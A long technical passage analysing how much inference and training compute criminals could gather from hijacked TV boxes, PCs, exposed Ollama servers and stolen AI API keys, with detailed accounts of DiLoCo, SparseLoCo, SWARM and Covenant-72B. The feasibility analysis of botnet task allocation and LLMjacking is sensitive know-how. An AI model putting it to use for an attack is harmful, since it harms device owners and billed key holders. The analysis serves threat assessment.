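| Task | Tokens written | TV box alone, 1-billion-parameter model, 5 tokens/s | 15 TV boxes, 26-billion-parameter model, 0.39 tokens/s | 8 GB graphics card, 12-billion-parameter model, 50 tokens/s |
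|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 200 | 40 seconds | 9 minutes | 4 seconds |
| One-page summary | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 43 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Problem that needs long reasoning | 20,000 | 67 minutes | 14 hours | 7 minutes |
| Agent job with many steps | 200,000 | 11 hours | 6 days | 67 minutes |

Work that divides into many short, independent pieces suits a botnet best. Examples include sorting a large collection of documents, translating short texts and writing thousands of brief messages, where nobody is waiting for any particular piece. A machine that disconnects partway through a piece loses only a few minutes of work, and the operator can give that piece to another machine. A million TV boxes online, each running a model with a billion parameters, could write a million 200-token messages in 40 seconds, though the messages would be badly written.

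A live text chat needs about 5 tokens a second to keep up with a reader. A graphics card or a good PC can generate text that fast, but a model split over the internet usually needs speculative decoding to do so. Voice calls are harder because callers notice even a one-second pause.

Long agent jobs are the worst fit for hijacked machines because the agent has to finish each step before it can choose the next, so adding machines doesn't shorten the job. IT-Administrator reports that Gemma 4 26B would need 71 to 150 hours on the TV boxes to set up a language model on a new device, and Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. At one departure every 40 minutes, a group of 15 boxes would lose a box more than 100 times during a 71-hour Gemma job.

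Reading a prompt can take as long as writing the answer. In the Radxa test, the Arm board read the prompt at about 5 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token document would take more than half an hour to read before the answer began. Agents reread instructions, files and the results of earlier steps, and keeping intermediate results in memory avoids only some of this work. Weak hardware is therefore much better suited to many short prompts and answers than to the same number of tokens in one long conversation.

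### What operators have done so far

The researchers used their own TV boxes, and the Mycelium advertisement does not prove that criminals run anything comparable. The most relevant part of the advertisement is its claimed method for distributing work. As Morag describes it, the software sorts infected machines by processor, graphics card, any language model already installed and any stolen access to commercial AI services. A controller then assigns each task based on its priority, its cost and what the machine can do, and retries failed tasks.

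Morag describes how this could work with three tiers of machines. Those with stolen access to a commercial model would get the most valuable tasks, those with their own model would write text in bulk, and those with only an ordinary processor would prepare data or pass on messages. The controller would send each task whole to a single machine, which avoids the delays of splitting a model across machines and, judging by the figures above, is the better approach. Morag thinks the individual functions are technically credible, but that much of the post is exaggerated and the whole offer may be fake.

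Some machines already run a language model before they are hijacked. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some owners open it to the internet without a password. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 such servers in 130 countries. That total covers nearly ten months of scanning, so changing addresses and short-lived servers inflate it. About 23,000 of the servers appeared persistently and accounted for most of the activity.

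Those 23,000 servers could matter more than millions of TV boxes. If we assume that a quarter of them have a graphics card that writes 50 tokens a second, together they would write nearly 290,000 tokens a second, more than five times the total for 2 million TV boxes at the measured speed. They may not be part of a botnet, since an outsider can use an open server without infecting it. But an estimate of what an operator could gather should include them as a separate class and note that their owners can close them at any time.

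Attackers who steal access to commercial models don't need the processing power to run models themselves. A customer's software sends an API key, a long password, with each request, and the AI company bills whoever owns the key. The security company Sysdig, which named this theft "LLMjacking" in 2024, estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, a smaller theft of $10,000 a day would buy 500 million tokens a day, or about 5,800 a second. Matching that with Gemma 4 26B at the speed measured in the test would take about 220,000 TV boxes, and the stolen account would give access to a far better model. But the AI company has a record of the requests and can cancel the key as soon as it or the customer notices the theft. Stolen keys don't belong in an estimate of a botnet's FLOP/s, but they are probably a better starting point for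 judging what a criminal can do with AI.

Published claims about AI botnets need checking for the same reason. In June 2026, a claim circulated that the "7777" botnet was training AI models. MITRE ATT&CK's *Quad7 Activity* describes 7777 as a network of hijacked home and small-office routers that several China-linked groups have used to guess passwords. The claim probably comes from a garbled version of a news story, *Chinese agents caught rebuilding botnets and stirring the pot* (Lyons, 2026). The story reported that China-linked operators had revived a botnet and, separately, that Chinese operatives had tried to influence public opinion about AI data centres.

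*JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026) covers a botnet revival reported the same day, apparently the one in her story. JDY has about 1,500 routers and other small devices, which its operators use to scan the internet for vulnerable systems. At 1e9 FLOP/s each, these devices have a combined peak of 1.5e12 FLOP/s, about 3% of one gaming PC's. Even 10,000 routers would have only a fifth of that PC's peak speed, and each would have too little memory for a useful language model.

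## Judge training in which every machine holds the whole model

Data parallelism is the simplest form of distributed training, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model and all the machines combine their gradients after each batch. This works well inside a data centre, where servers exchange data at hundreds of gigabits per second. Epoch AI's estimate that the same method would take 5,000 years over home connections has four steps:

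1. DeepSeek v3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
2. For each update, a machine sends 671 billion gradients and receives as many back. At 32 bits each, that is 4.3e13 bits.
3. At 60 megabits per second, one exchange takes about 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days.
4. The 235,000 exchanges take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds down to 5,000.

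The estimate leaves out the time spent on training arithmetic, so faster processors wouldn't shorten it. It also assumes that uploads and downloads take turns on one 60-megabit connection. If a home could download much faster than it uploads, and do both at once, the total would fall to about 2,700 years.

By the same calculation, if each exchange may take ten minutes, ordinary data parallelism could handle a model of at most roughly 600 million parameters. To train a larger model, the machines must exchange updates less often, send less each time, or both.

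### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each machine train alone for many batches before it contacts the others. It works in five steps:

1. Every machine starts from the same shared model and keeps a spare copy of it.
2. Each machine trains its own model on its own text for a set number of batches, called local steps. It uses an ordinary training method such as AdamW, a variant of Adam.
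3. Each machine subtracts its new parameters from the spare copy. The difference is its "pseudo-gradient", which stands in for a gradient but covers all the local steps at once.
4. The machines average their pseudo-gradients.
5. Each machine applies the average to the spare copy, and all of them again hold the same model.

Steps 3 to 5 make up a synchronisation round. The last step, the outer update, includes momentum, which carries part of the direction of earlier rounds into the current one:

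m = β × previous m + Δ

new shared model = old shared model − α × (Δ + β × m)

Here Δ is the average pseudo-gradient, α sets the size of the update and β sets how much of the earlier direction remains. With α = 1 and β = 0, the outer update would average the machines' models. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 512 million parameters on eight workers. Momentum lowered the final loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.87 to 2.76.

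Going from one local step to 500 cuts the traffic 500-fold. The original DiLoCo experiments found only a small loss of quality at that setting, but they used models of at most 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) repeated the work with a 150-million-parameter model on eight workers. DiLoCo reached a perplexity, another error measure in which lower is better, of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation.

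The DiLoCo model matched ordinary training only at the end of the run. Halfway through, it was much worse than an ordinary model trained for the same number of steps, and four workers would have been a better choice than eight. A larger model also needed more frequent exchanges. With 1.1 billion parameters and four workers, exchanging updates every 500 local steps gave a perplexity of 11.14, and exchanging them every 125 steps gave 10.76, compared with 10.52 for ordinary training.

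Jaghouar and colleagues also trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model across Canada, Finland and two US states, over connections of 127 to 935 megabits per second. Each of the four workers had eight H100s. The workers trained alone for about 67 minutes between exchanges. Each exchange took about five minutes, and together the exchanges took 6.9% of the total time.

DiLoCo still sends everything in one burst, during which the processors wait. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues. The total traffic stays the same but is spread evenly over time. Epoch AI estimates the combined saving from Streaming DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers at about 100-fold, which would shorten the 5,300 years for DeepSeek v3 to 53.

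### Sending less in each round

The simplest way to shrink an update is to round its numbers to fewer bits, but there seems to be a limit to how far this can go. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested this at Google on a 2-billion-parameter model. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%. Rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and the model failed almost every vision test.

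SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues introduced, gets by with 2 bits. It also sends only a small share of the numbers:

sent = Q(Top-k(β × e + Δ))

new e = β × e + Δ − sent

new shared model = old shared model − α × average of everything sent

Δ is again one machine's pseudo-gradient, and e holds what the machine has not yet sent. Top-k divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and keeps the k largest changes in each block. Q sorts those changes into four bins, which takes 2 bits per number, and adds a short table of each bin's average.

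Error feedback means keeping the unsent remainder and adding it to the next round's change. Suppose a parameter ought to change by 0.3 each round, but only changes of at least 1 are large enough to be sent from its block. With β = 0.95, the stored amount grows from 0.3 to 0.59, then 0.86, then 1.11, so the machine sends the change in the fourth round instead of losing it. The store also accumulates changes over several rounds, as momentum does, and SparseLoCo uses it in place of DiLoCo's outer momentum.

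The next table gives results for the 512-million-parameter model, trained on 10 billion tokens with eight workers. Total traffic is the size of each update multiplied by the number of rounds.

| Method | Share of numbers sent | Size of one update | Rounds | Total sent per worker | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
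| SparseLoCo, 15 local steps | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 local steps | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At 3.12%, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training with about 900 times less traffic. The difference from Google's 2-bit result probably comes from error feedback, which Google's paper doesn't describe using. This is a guess, because the two experiments differ in other ways too.

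### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

Two internet runs show what these methods achieve outside the laboratory. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Covenant AI used SparseLoCo for Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, described in March 2026. Their report gives the figures for both:

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion |
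| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Nodes per round | Up to 14, each with eight H100s | Up to 20, each with at least eight B200s |
| Local steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Communication time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% |

The B200 is a newer Nvidia data-centre chip, about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so each Covenant node had the peak speed of about 18 H100s. In May 2026, Rahman still listed Covenant-72B as the largest published run using a DiLoCo-type method.

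The 94.5% is the share of time the nodes weren't waiting for the network, so it isn't the utilisation used in the chain of factors. In each round, a node processed 30 batches of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long. By the standard formula, that takes 5.1e18 FLOP, or 4.3e15 FLOP/s over 20 minutes. Eight B200s have a peak of about 1.8e16 FLOP/s, so the nodes reached about 24% of their peak.

The same calculation gives 8.6e16 FLOP/s for 20 nodes, the peak speed of 86 H100s. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9e17 FLOP/s, about ten times as much. Epoch AI's figure is close to the combined 8-bit peak of the 24 nodes that were active on average, so it may be the hardware's peak speed instead of the speed achieved in training.

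### How Covenant AI checked the participants

Anyone with the hardware could join Covenant-72B and earn rewards through a blockchain, so some participants had a reason to submit useless or copied updates. A program called a validator tested the submissions in several ways:

- It applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the error fell on a small sample of text. It tested only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking of them all.
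- It compared the improvement on the text assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text. A participant whose update helped more on the other text got a negative score, because the update probably came from someone else.
- It checked that every participant was responding and was working from the current shared model.

Covenant AI also rescaled each update against the median update size before averaging, so no participant could dominate the result. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model. The other 31% of submissions were unused, partly because the organisers deliberately kept more nodes active than they needed. The whole run had at least 70 participants.

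A hijacker needs such checks less, since owners who don't know about the training won't try to cheat. But faulty machines can still send bad updates, and so can an investigator who controls an infected device.

### How good the models were

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%.

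The MMLU result depends heavily on the last 14 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the training text. Covenant AI switched to higher-quality data for that stage, including instructions, code and mathematics, and the score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data make the comparison with other models imprecise. Their results support the narrower conclusion that 20 well-equipped nodes can train a model comparable to one trained in a data centre three years earlier.

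Other internet runs have done much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, below the 41.7% of Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Nous Research used a different method, which compresses the updates but sends them after every batch.

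### The 70-second exchange doesn't fit the stated connection

Communication time is the figure that matters most when applying Covenant-72B's result to home connections. Lidin and colleagues report that it averaged 70 seconds per round, with each node limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. The size of the updates provides a way to check this average.

SparseLoCo kept 64 numbers from every block of 4,096, or one in 64. Each needed 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. That makes 14 bits for every 64 parameters, against 2,048 bits for sending all 64 in 32-bit form, which gives the reported 146-fold compression. An update for 72.7 billion parameters comes to about 2 GB.

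Uploading 2 GB at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange. Each node also has to download the other 19 nodes' updates, 38 GB in all, which takes about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Even if uploads and downloads overlapped completely, the nodes would compute for only about 66% of the time, not 94.5%.

The figures would fit if the connections were eight times as fast. The upload would then take 18 seconds at 880 megabits per second, and the downloads would take 76 seconds at 4 gigabits per second, or about 64 seconds with the average of 16.9 contributors. The limit could apply to each of a node's eight GPUs, or "megabits" in the report could be an error for "megabytes", and either would explain the factor of eight.

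An earlier SparseLoCo run supports the same conclusion. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 nodes, supposedly with the same limits per node, and each exchange reportedly took 12 seconds. If the run used the same compression, uploads alone would have taken 16 seconds at 110 megabits per second. At eight times the stated speeds, the upload and downloads together would have taken about 8 seconds.

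The report says "each node", so the question remains open, but the reported times aren't possible on the connections it describes. An estimate for hijacked machines should not treat Covenant-72B as proof that a 72-billion-parameter model can train efficiently at home internet speeds. The training run probably needed several gigabits per second at each node.

### Home machines can train only small models

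Each of Covenant-72B's nodes had over a terabyte of GPU memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, an 8 GB graphics card can train at most half a billion parameters, and fewer once it stores the intermediate results. Using 16-bit numbers throughout would raise the limit to a billion. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo also need the spare copy of the shared model and the store of past changes, which take another 8 bytes per parameter. A PC could keep these in its main memory, as Covenant-72B's nodes did with data they didn't currently need in GPU memory.

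A model that small needs very little training. For half a billion parameters, the Chinchilla scaling law suggests training on 10 billion tokens, which takes 3e19 FLOP. One gaming PC that sustains 1e13 FLOP/s would finish in 35 days, so the operator gains little from a botnet of thousands of devices.

By contrast, 10,000 such PCs would perform 8.6e23 FLOP in 100 days, more than Covenant-72B needed. For a model of half a billion parameters, that is nearly 30,000 times the Chinchilla amount. Using it all would require 290 trillion tokens of text, about 20 times as much as DeepSeek v3 used. The extra training would improve the model only slightly, because its size limits what it can learn. Comparing the botnet's total FLOP with Covenant-72B's would therefore be badly misleading.

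Hijacked servers are the exception. One with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory and could train a model with about 40 billion parameters in 32-bit form, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

### Downloads grow with the number of machines

In SparseLoCo, each machine uploads one update but downloads every other machine's. With Covenant-72B's compression, an update for a model with half a billion parameters is about 14 MB and takes two seconds to upload over a 60-megabit connection. With 1,000 machines, each has to download 14 GB per round, which takes six minutes at 300 megabits per second, close to the average US download speed. With 10,000 machines, it takes about an hour.

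Servers could combine the updates and send each machine only the result. The machines choose different parameters to update, so with hundreds of machines the combined update would cover most of the model. At 8 bits per parameter, it would be 500 MB, which downloads in 13 seconds however many machines take part. But the servers would have to send 5 TB per round to 10,000 machines, or 33 gigabits per second if a round takes 20 minutes.

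DiLoCo usually avoids the problem by arranging the machines in a ring, where each passes partial sums to the next. Every machine then sends and receives a little less than twice the size of the model, however many machines there are. But the ring works poorly for home PCs because one slow or missing machine holds up all the others.

### Efficiency falls as copies multiply

The more copies train separately, the less each adds. Epoch AI estimates this loss from a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues, in which going from one node to eight was equivalent to dividing the training computation by 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 nodes gives a sixfold loss. The table also covers the sizes in between and one larger size, assuming that every eightfold increase in nodes divides the computation by another 1.5.

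| Nodes | Computation needed for the same result | Nodes' worth of useful work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 5 |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 41 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | 260 |
| 10,000 | 6 times | 1,700 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 times | 10,600 |

Adding nodes still helps, but ten times as many do only about 6.4 times as much useful work.

One cause is that the copies move in different directions. Douillard and colleagues found that the changes different groups of machines made to the model, called pseudo-gradients, were almost at right angles. Averaging M such changes gives a change about 1/√M as long as each one. With 16 copies, the average is a quarter as long, and with 10,000 it would be a hundredth, so the shared model would barely move in each round. Google's researchers corrected this by averaging length and direction separately. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, the correction raised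 the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5. In their tests, quality held up from two to eight copies and fell slightly at 16.

According to Rahman, the loss is smaller for large models because separate copies of a large model learn more similar things. Home machines are also at a disadvantage here because there would be a great many of them and each could hold only a small model.

### Rahman's cost model

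Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate how cheaply a developer could train large models on hardware scattered in small clusters. It multiplies the computation performed by several efficiency factors:

- The penalty for infrequent exchanges is 1 − a × log10(H), where H is the number of local steps and a shrinks as the model grows. For 250 billion parameters, a is about 0.05, so 50 local steps leave an efficiency of 0.91.
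- Compression leaves 0.99 at 150-fold, a value Rahman took from Covenant-72B.
- Differences between the copies leave between 0.15 and 0.90, which makes this the largest loss in most of the runs.
- Splitting one copy across several nodes adds a further loss.

Each node's memory limits the size of the model, which can leave it too small for the amount of computation used to train it. A separate factor accounts for this. Multiplying it by the other factors gives the efficiency of the distributed method, which is the last factor in the chain. The table shows the cheapest setups in which each node holds a whole copy of the model, assuming connections of 100 megabits per second.

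| Training run to match | Nodes | Efficiency before the model-size penalty | Model-size penalty | Combined | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.78 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek v3 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.58 | $6.3 million |
| 1e25 FLOP | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.23 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.10 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.05 | $441 million |

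The "runs to match" figures account for only the first efficiency column. After the model-size penalty, the 34 nodes produce a model as good as one trained with 6.4e24 FLOP in a data centre. The efficiency of 0.5 in the invented botnet example was therefore too high for more than about ten nodes.

Each node is a cluster that the developer buys, with the computing power of 16 H100s. The 34 nodes for a 1e25 FLOP training run contain 544 Nvidia GH200 chips, which combine a processor with a GPU and have more memory than an H100. Each node holds the whole model, which has 160 billion parameters. Rahman estimates that limiting nodes to the memory of 16 H100s would raise the cost by roughly half.

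The next table shows how much the cost of reaching 1e25 FLOP depends on the connection:

| Connection speed | Nodes | Parameters | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | 91 billion | $13 million |
| 300 megabits per second | 23 | 91 billion | $19 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | 160 billion | $31 million |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | 250 billion | $119 million |
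| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | 310 billion | $2.8 billion |

When bandwidth falls from 100 to 10 megabits per second, the cost rises about 90-fold. At 10 megabits per second, holding a full copy of the model on every node is no longer the cheapest option, so the simulator splits each copy across two nodes. This comparison somewhat overstates the rise because the larger model suits the amount of computation better. After adjusting for quality, the rise is about 60-fold.

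A hijacker doesn't pay for the hardware, so the number and type of nodes matter more than their price. Two hijacked servers in the same rack, with eight H100s each, would match one node's computing power. The simulator also allows a run to last up to 740 days. Finishing in 100 days would take at least 250 nodes instead of 34, and more in practice, because extra copies of the model reduce efficiency. A botnet of home PCs can't reproduce any of these setups, because matching 16 H100s would take hundreds of gaming PCs, each with its own 8 GB memory.

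Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, so the estimates for larger setups are extrapolations. Covenant-72B has since tested the model at 72 billion parameters, and Rahman raised the assumed compression from 16-fold to 150-fold as a result. For 34 nodes, the simulator gives an efficiency of 0.37, while Epoch AI's rule gives about 0.50. These are fairly close, but neither is based on tests with nearly as many machines as a botnet has.

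### Slow and missing machines

Ordinary DiLoCo waits for the slowest machine in every round. Even in the four-site OpenDiLoCo run, where every worker had the same GPUs, the fastest one sometimes sat idle. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the wait by letting groups of chips, called learners, train continuously while a central program, the syncer, combines their work:

1. Each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed, and keeps training.
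2. The syncer handles one of 24 fragments of the model at a time. It waits for a minimum number of learners, which was one in most of Google's tests, and then briefly longer in case others report.
3. It combines the learners' versions of the fragment, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text and none to those that are missing.
4. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which replace their own version without stopping.

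Douillard and colleagues mixed two types of chip whose speeds differed by 18%, then added a further 10% of random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the hardware did useful work only 84% of the time. Waiting for just one raised this to 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the brief extra wait brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the hardware working 100% of the time.

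The researchers also simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so one failed more than twice a minute. Training with eight independent learners kept the hardware doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips. The two models were about equally good. A botnet of 1,000 PCs that each stayed online for ten hours at a time would lose machines nearly as often. But in Google's simulation, a learner hit by a failure paused only until it had reorganised itself to continue without the failed chips. In the botnet, each PC would be a separate learner, which would stop altogether when the PC disconnected.

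Another test is closer to how home PCs behave. Google's team started with four learners and added up to 12 more for part of the run, to imitate a daily cycle of spare capacity. Training took 38% less time than with four learners throughout, with no loss of quality. Even an unlimited number of extra learners could have saved at most 50%, because the four original learners did half of the run's computation alone.

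A machine that disconnects briefly can keep working with slightly outdated parameters, and the regular fragments bring it up to date. After a longer absence, it needs a fresh copy of the model and optimiser state from another learner, which together contain three numbers per parameter. For a model with half a billion parameters in 32-bit form, the copy is 6 GB, and another PC would take about 13 minutes to upload it at 60 megabits per second. If 10,000 PCs each stayed for ten hours, about 220 of them would be uploading copies at any moment, which the network could manage. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, one copy would take nearly 18 hours at 110 megabits per second.

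Decoupled DiLoCo still needs fast connections for models of any size. With eight sites, a 5-billion-parameter model, five-second steps and 4-bit numbers, it needs 170 megabits per second, almost three times the home upload speed, to spend 95% of the time computing. This is partly because the learners exchange data more often, synchronising every fragment once in 24 steps. Machines with longer steps would need less bandwidth.

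The method also tolerates only moderate differences between machines. Google tested a speed difference of 18%, but a gaming PC sustains about 1,000 times the speed of a TV box. Every learner has to hold the whole model, and a TV box with 1 GB free can train about 60 million parameters. An operator who used TV boxes and gaming PCs in the same run would have to shrink the model to an eighth of what the graphics cards could hold.

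## Judge training in which the model is split across machines

A machine that can't hold a whole model can hold a few of its layers. In 2026 the company Pluralis trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 138 GB of memory, far more than any home PC has on its graphics card, but 18 cards with 8 GB each could hold it. In pipeline parallelism, each machine runs its own layers and passes the results to the next machine, as Petals does for inference. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) argues that small participants have to split the model in some way, because data parallelism requires every node to store and run the whole model.

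Splitting a model across machines requires a lot of network traffic, because every batch has to cross the network at each boundary between machines. In data parallelism with infrequent exchanges, a machine sends only one update per round, however much text it has processed. A machine in a split model sends forward its activations, the numbers its layers produce for each token, and later receives an equal number of gradients. Pluralis's model represents each token as 5,120 numbers, so a text of 4,096 tokens produces 84 MB of activations in 32-bit form, which take 11 seconds to upload over a 60-megabit home connection. Over the 500 billion tokens of that run, uncompressed traffic across each boundary would have totaled about 20 petabytes in both directions.

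Data centres often use sharded data parallelism instead, which spreads each layer's parameters over many machines and gathers them whenever the layer runs. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) estimated in *SWARM Parallelism* that this would add 5.5 minutes to every forward and backward pass of a 1-billion-parameter model at 100 megabits per second.

### How SWARM parallelism works

An ordinary pipeline stops when one machine leaves, and its slowest machine sets the pace for all the others. SWARM, which researchers at Yandex, HSE University and the University of Washington developed, gives each part of the model to several interchangeable machines, called peers:

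1. The organisers divide the layers into stages, and several peers hold each stage.
2. A small program called a trainer takes a batch of text and looks up in a shared directory which peers serve each stage.
3. The trainer sends the batch to a peer in the first stage, gets the result back and sends it to a peer in the next stage. It always picks the peer with the least accumulated processing time, so a peer that works twice as fast gets twice as many batches.
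4. After the last stage, the trainer sends the gradients back through the stages in reverse order.
5. If a peer fails to answer, the trainer sends the batch to another peer with the same layers and avoids the failed one until it announces itself again.
6. When the peers have processed enough text, those in each stage average their gradients and update their parameters.

Each batch takes a partly random route that favors faster peers. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working peer.

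Departures can still leave one stage short of machines. Every five minutes, the peers compare how much work is waiting at each stage. The least busy peer in the least loaded stage then moves to the most loaded one, downloads that stage's parameters and optimiser state, and starts work there. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this using 32 hours of records from rented cloud machines that came and went. In the last hour, throughput was 89% of the best possible with these moves and 45% without them.

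Downloading a full stage between home PCs with 8 GB cards would take 13 minutes, as calculated earlier, which is longer than the five minutes between moves.

### The square-cube law

Ryabinin and colleagues noticed that larger models can need less network traffic relative to their computation. They named this the square-cube law, after the rule that an object's volume grows faster than its surface. For a language model, the argument depends on its width, the number of values that represent each token:

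1. A layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so training it takes about 72d² operations per token.
2. A machine in the middle of the pipeline sends d activations forward and d gradients back for each token.
3. Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic and quadruples the computation.

A wider layer keeps the processor busy for longer between messages. Dividing the traffic per token by the time the machine spends on each token gives the connection it needs:

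upload speed = bits per number × FLOP/s ÷ (36 × layers on the machine × width)

The table applies this to the gaming PC from the earlier chapters, which sustains 1e13 FLOP/s, with one layer on each machine. The last column assumes compression cuts the traffic 100-fold relative to 32-bit numbers.

| Width | Memory to train one layer | Upload needed at 8 bits | Upload needed with 100-fold compression |
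|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.1 GB | 2,900 Mbit/s | 116 Mbit/s |
| 4,096 | 3.2 GB | 540 Mbit/s | 22 Mbit/s |
| 12,288 | 29 GB | 180 Mbit/s | 7 Mbit/s |

At 8 bits per value, a 60-megabit-per-second upload stops being the bottleneck when the model's width reaches about 37,000, three times that of GPT-3, and training one layer of that width would take 263 GB of memory. Compressing the data 100-fold lowers the required width to about 1,500. Splitting a model across home connections is therefore realistic only if the compression works.

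The law also stops helping once a machine's memory is full. An 8 GB card can train half a billion parameters. Training them takes 3e9 operations per token whether they form one wide layer or several narrow ones, so making the model wider only adds traffic. At 8 bits, the card must upload 220 megabits per second at a width of 4,096 and 320 at a width of 6,000. The law helps big models on machines with large memories, which most hijacked PCs don't have.

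The formula gives a minimum. Ryabinin and colleagues measured the network traffic of T4s, small Nvidia data-centre chips from 2018, each running 16 layers of width 4,096 at 8 bits. Each T4 needed about 318 megabits per second of upload to stay fully busy, while the formula gives 220 even at the chip's peak speed. The trainers probably account for much of the difference, because they run on the same machines and every result passes through them.

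### What the SWARM experiments found

The researchers first measured what share of the time a GPU spent computing instead of waiting for the network. They used servers with one V100 each and limited the connections to 500 megabits per second. Latency here is the time a message takes to reach another machine and return.

| Model | Width | Busy, no added latency | Busy, 100 ms latency |
|---|---|---|---|
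| Small | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| Medium | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3-sized layers | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |
| Medium, three layers per server, 8-bit traffic | 4,096 | 90% | 72% |

The results follow the square-cube law. Like Covenant-72B's 94.5%, they are shares of time and not utilisation.

Latency slowed SWARM much less than GPipe, an earlier system with a fixed pipeline. Adding about 100 milliseconds to every message raised the time for one large batch of the medium model from 44 to 48 minutes with SWARM, and from 40 to 109 minutes with GPipe. SWARM's peers keep a queue of batches, so they can process one batch while waiting for messages about another.

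In the main experiment, 400 T4s in rented cloud machines, which the provider could take back at any time, trained a language model for about four weeks. The model's error fell about as fast as it did when 128 A100s, a much faster Nvidia chip, trained the same model with ordinary data parallelism. The model had only 1 billion parameters, but it used each layer 16 times in a row, so it took as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model. Reusing layers also left the peers with far fewer gradients to average. With this design, the T4s reached 92% of the throughput they would have had with a perfect network, compared with 46% with ordinary layers.

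### Compressing the activations 100-fold

In SWARM's tests, sending activations in 8 bits did no measurable harm, but a small model needed 26% more training steps to reach the same error when the activations were compressed further by a narrow layer at the boundary that halved the traffic. Pluralis's Protocol Models cut the traffic by up to 100-fold. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that billion-parameter models trained this way over connections of 80 megabits per second learned as well as models in a data centre with links of 100 gigabits per second.

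The method changes the model itself. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next machine needs that total. Pluralis restricts every layer to changing the total along the same small set of directions, about 51 out of 5,120 in the 2026 model. The next machine can then reconstruct the total exactly from 51 numbers and a fixed part that both machines already have, just as two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. The machines send gradients back in the same compressed form.

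No information is lost in transit, but the layers are more restricted in what they can learn. The model has 8.6 billion parameters, while the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion.

Epoch AI counts two Pluralis models from 2025. One has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 7.5 billion and was trained by a volunteer network in a run called Node0. In that run, machines with the same layers had to exchange gradients before every update, and waiting for these exchanges became the main bottleneck.

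### The 2026 run on graphics cards

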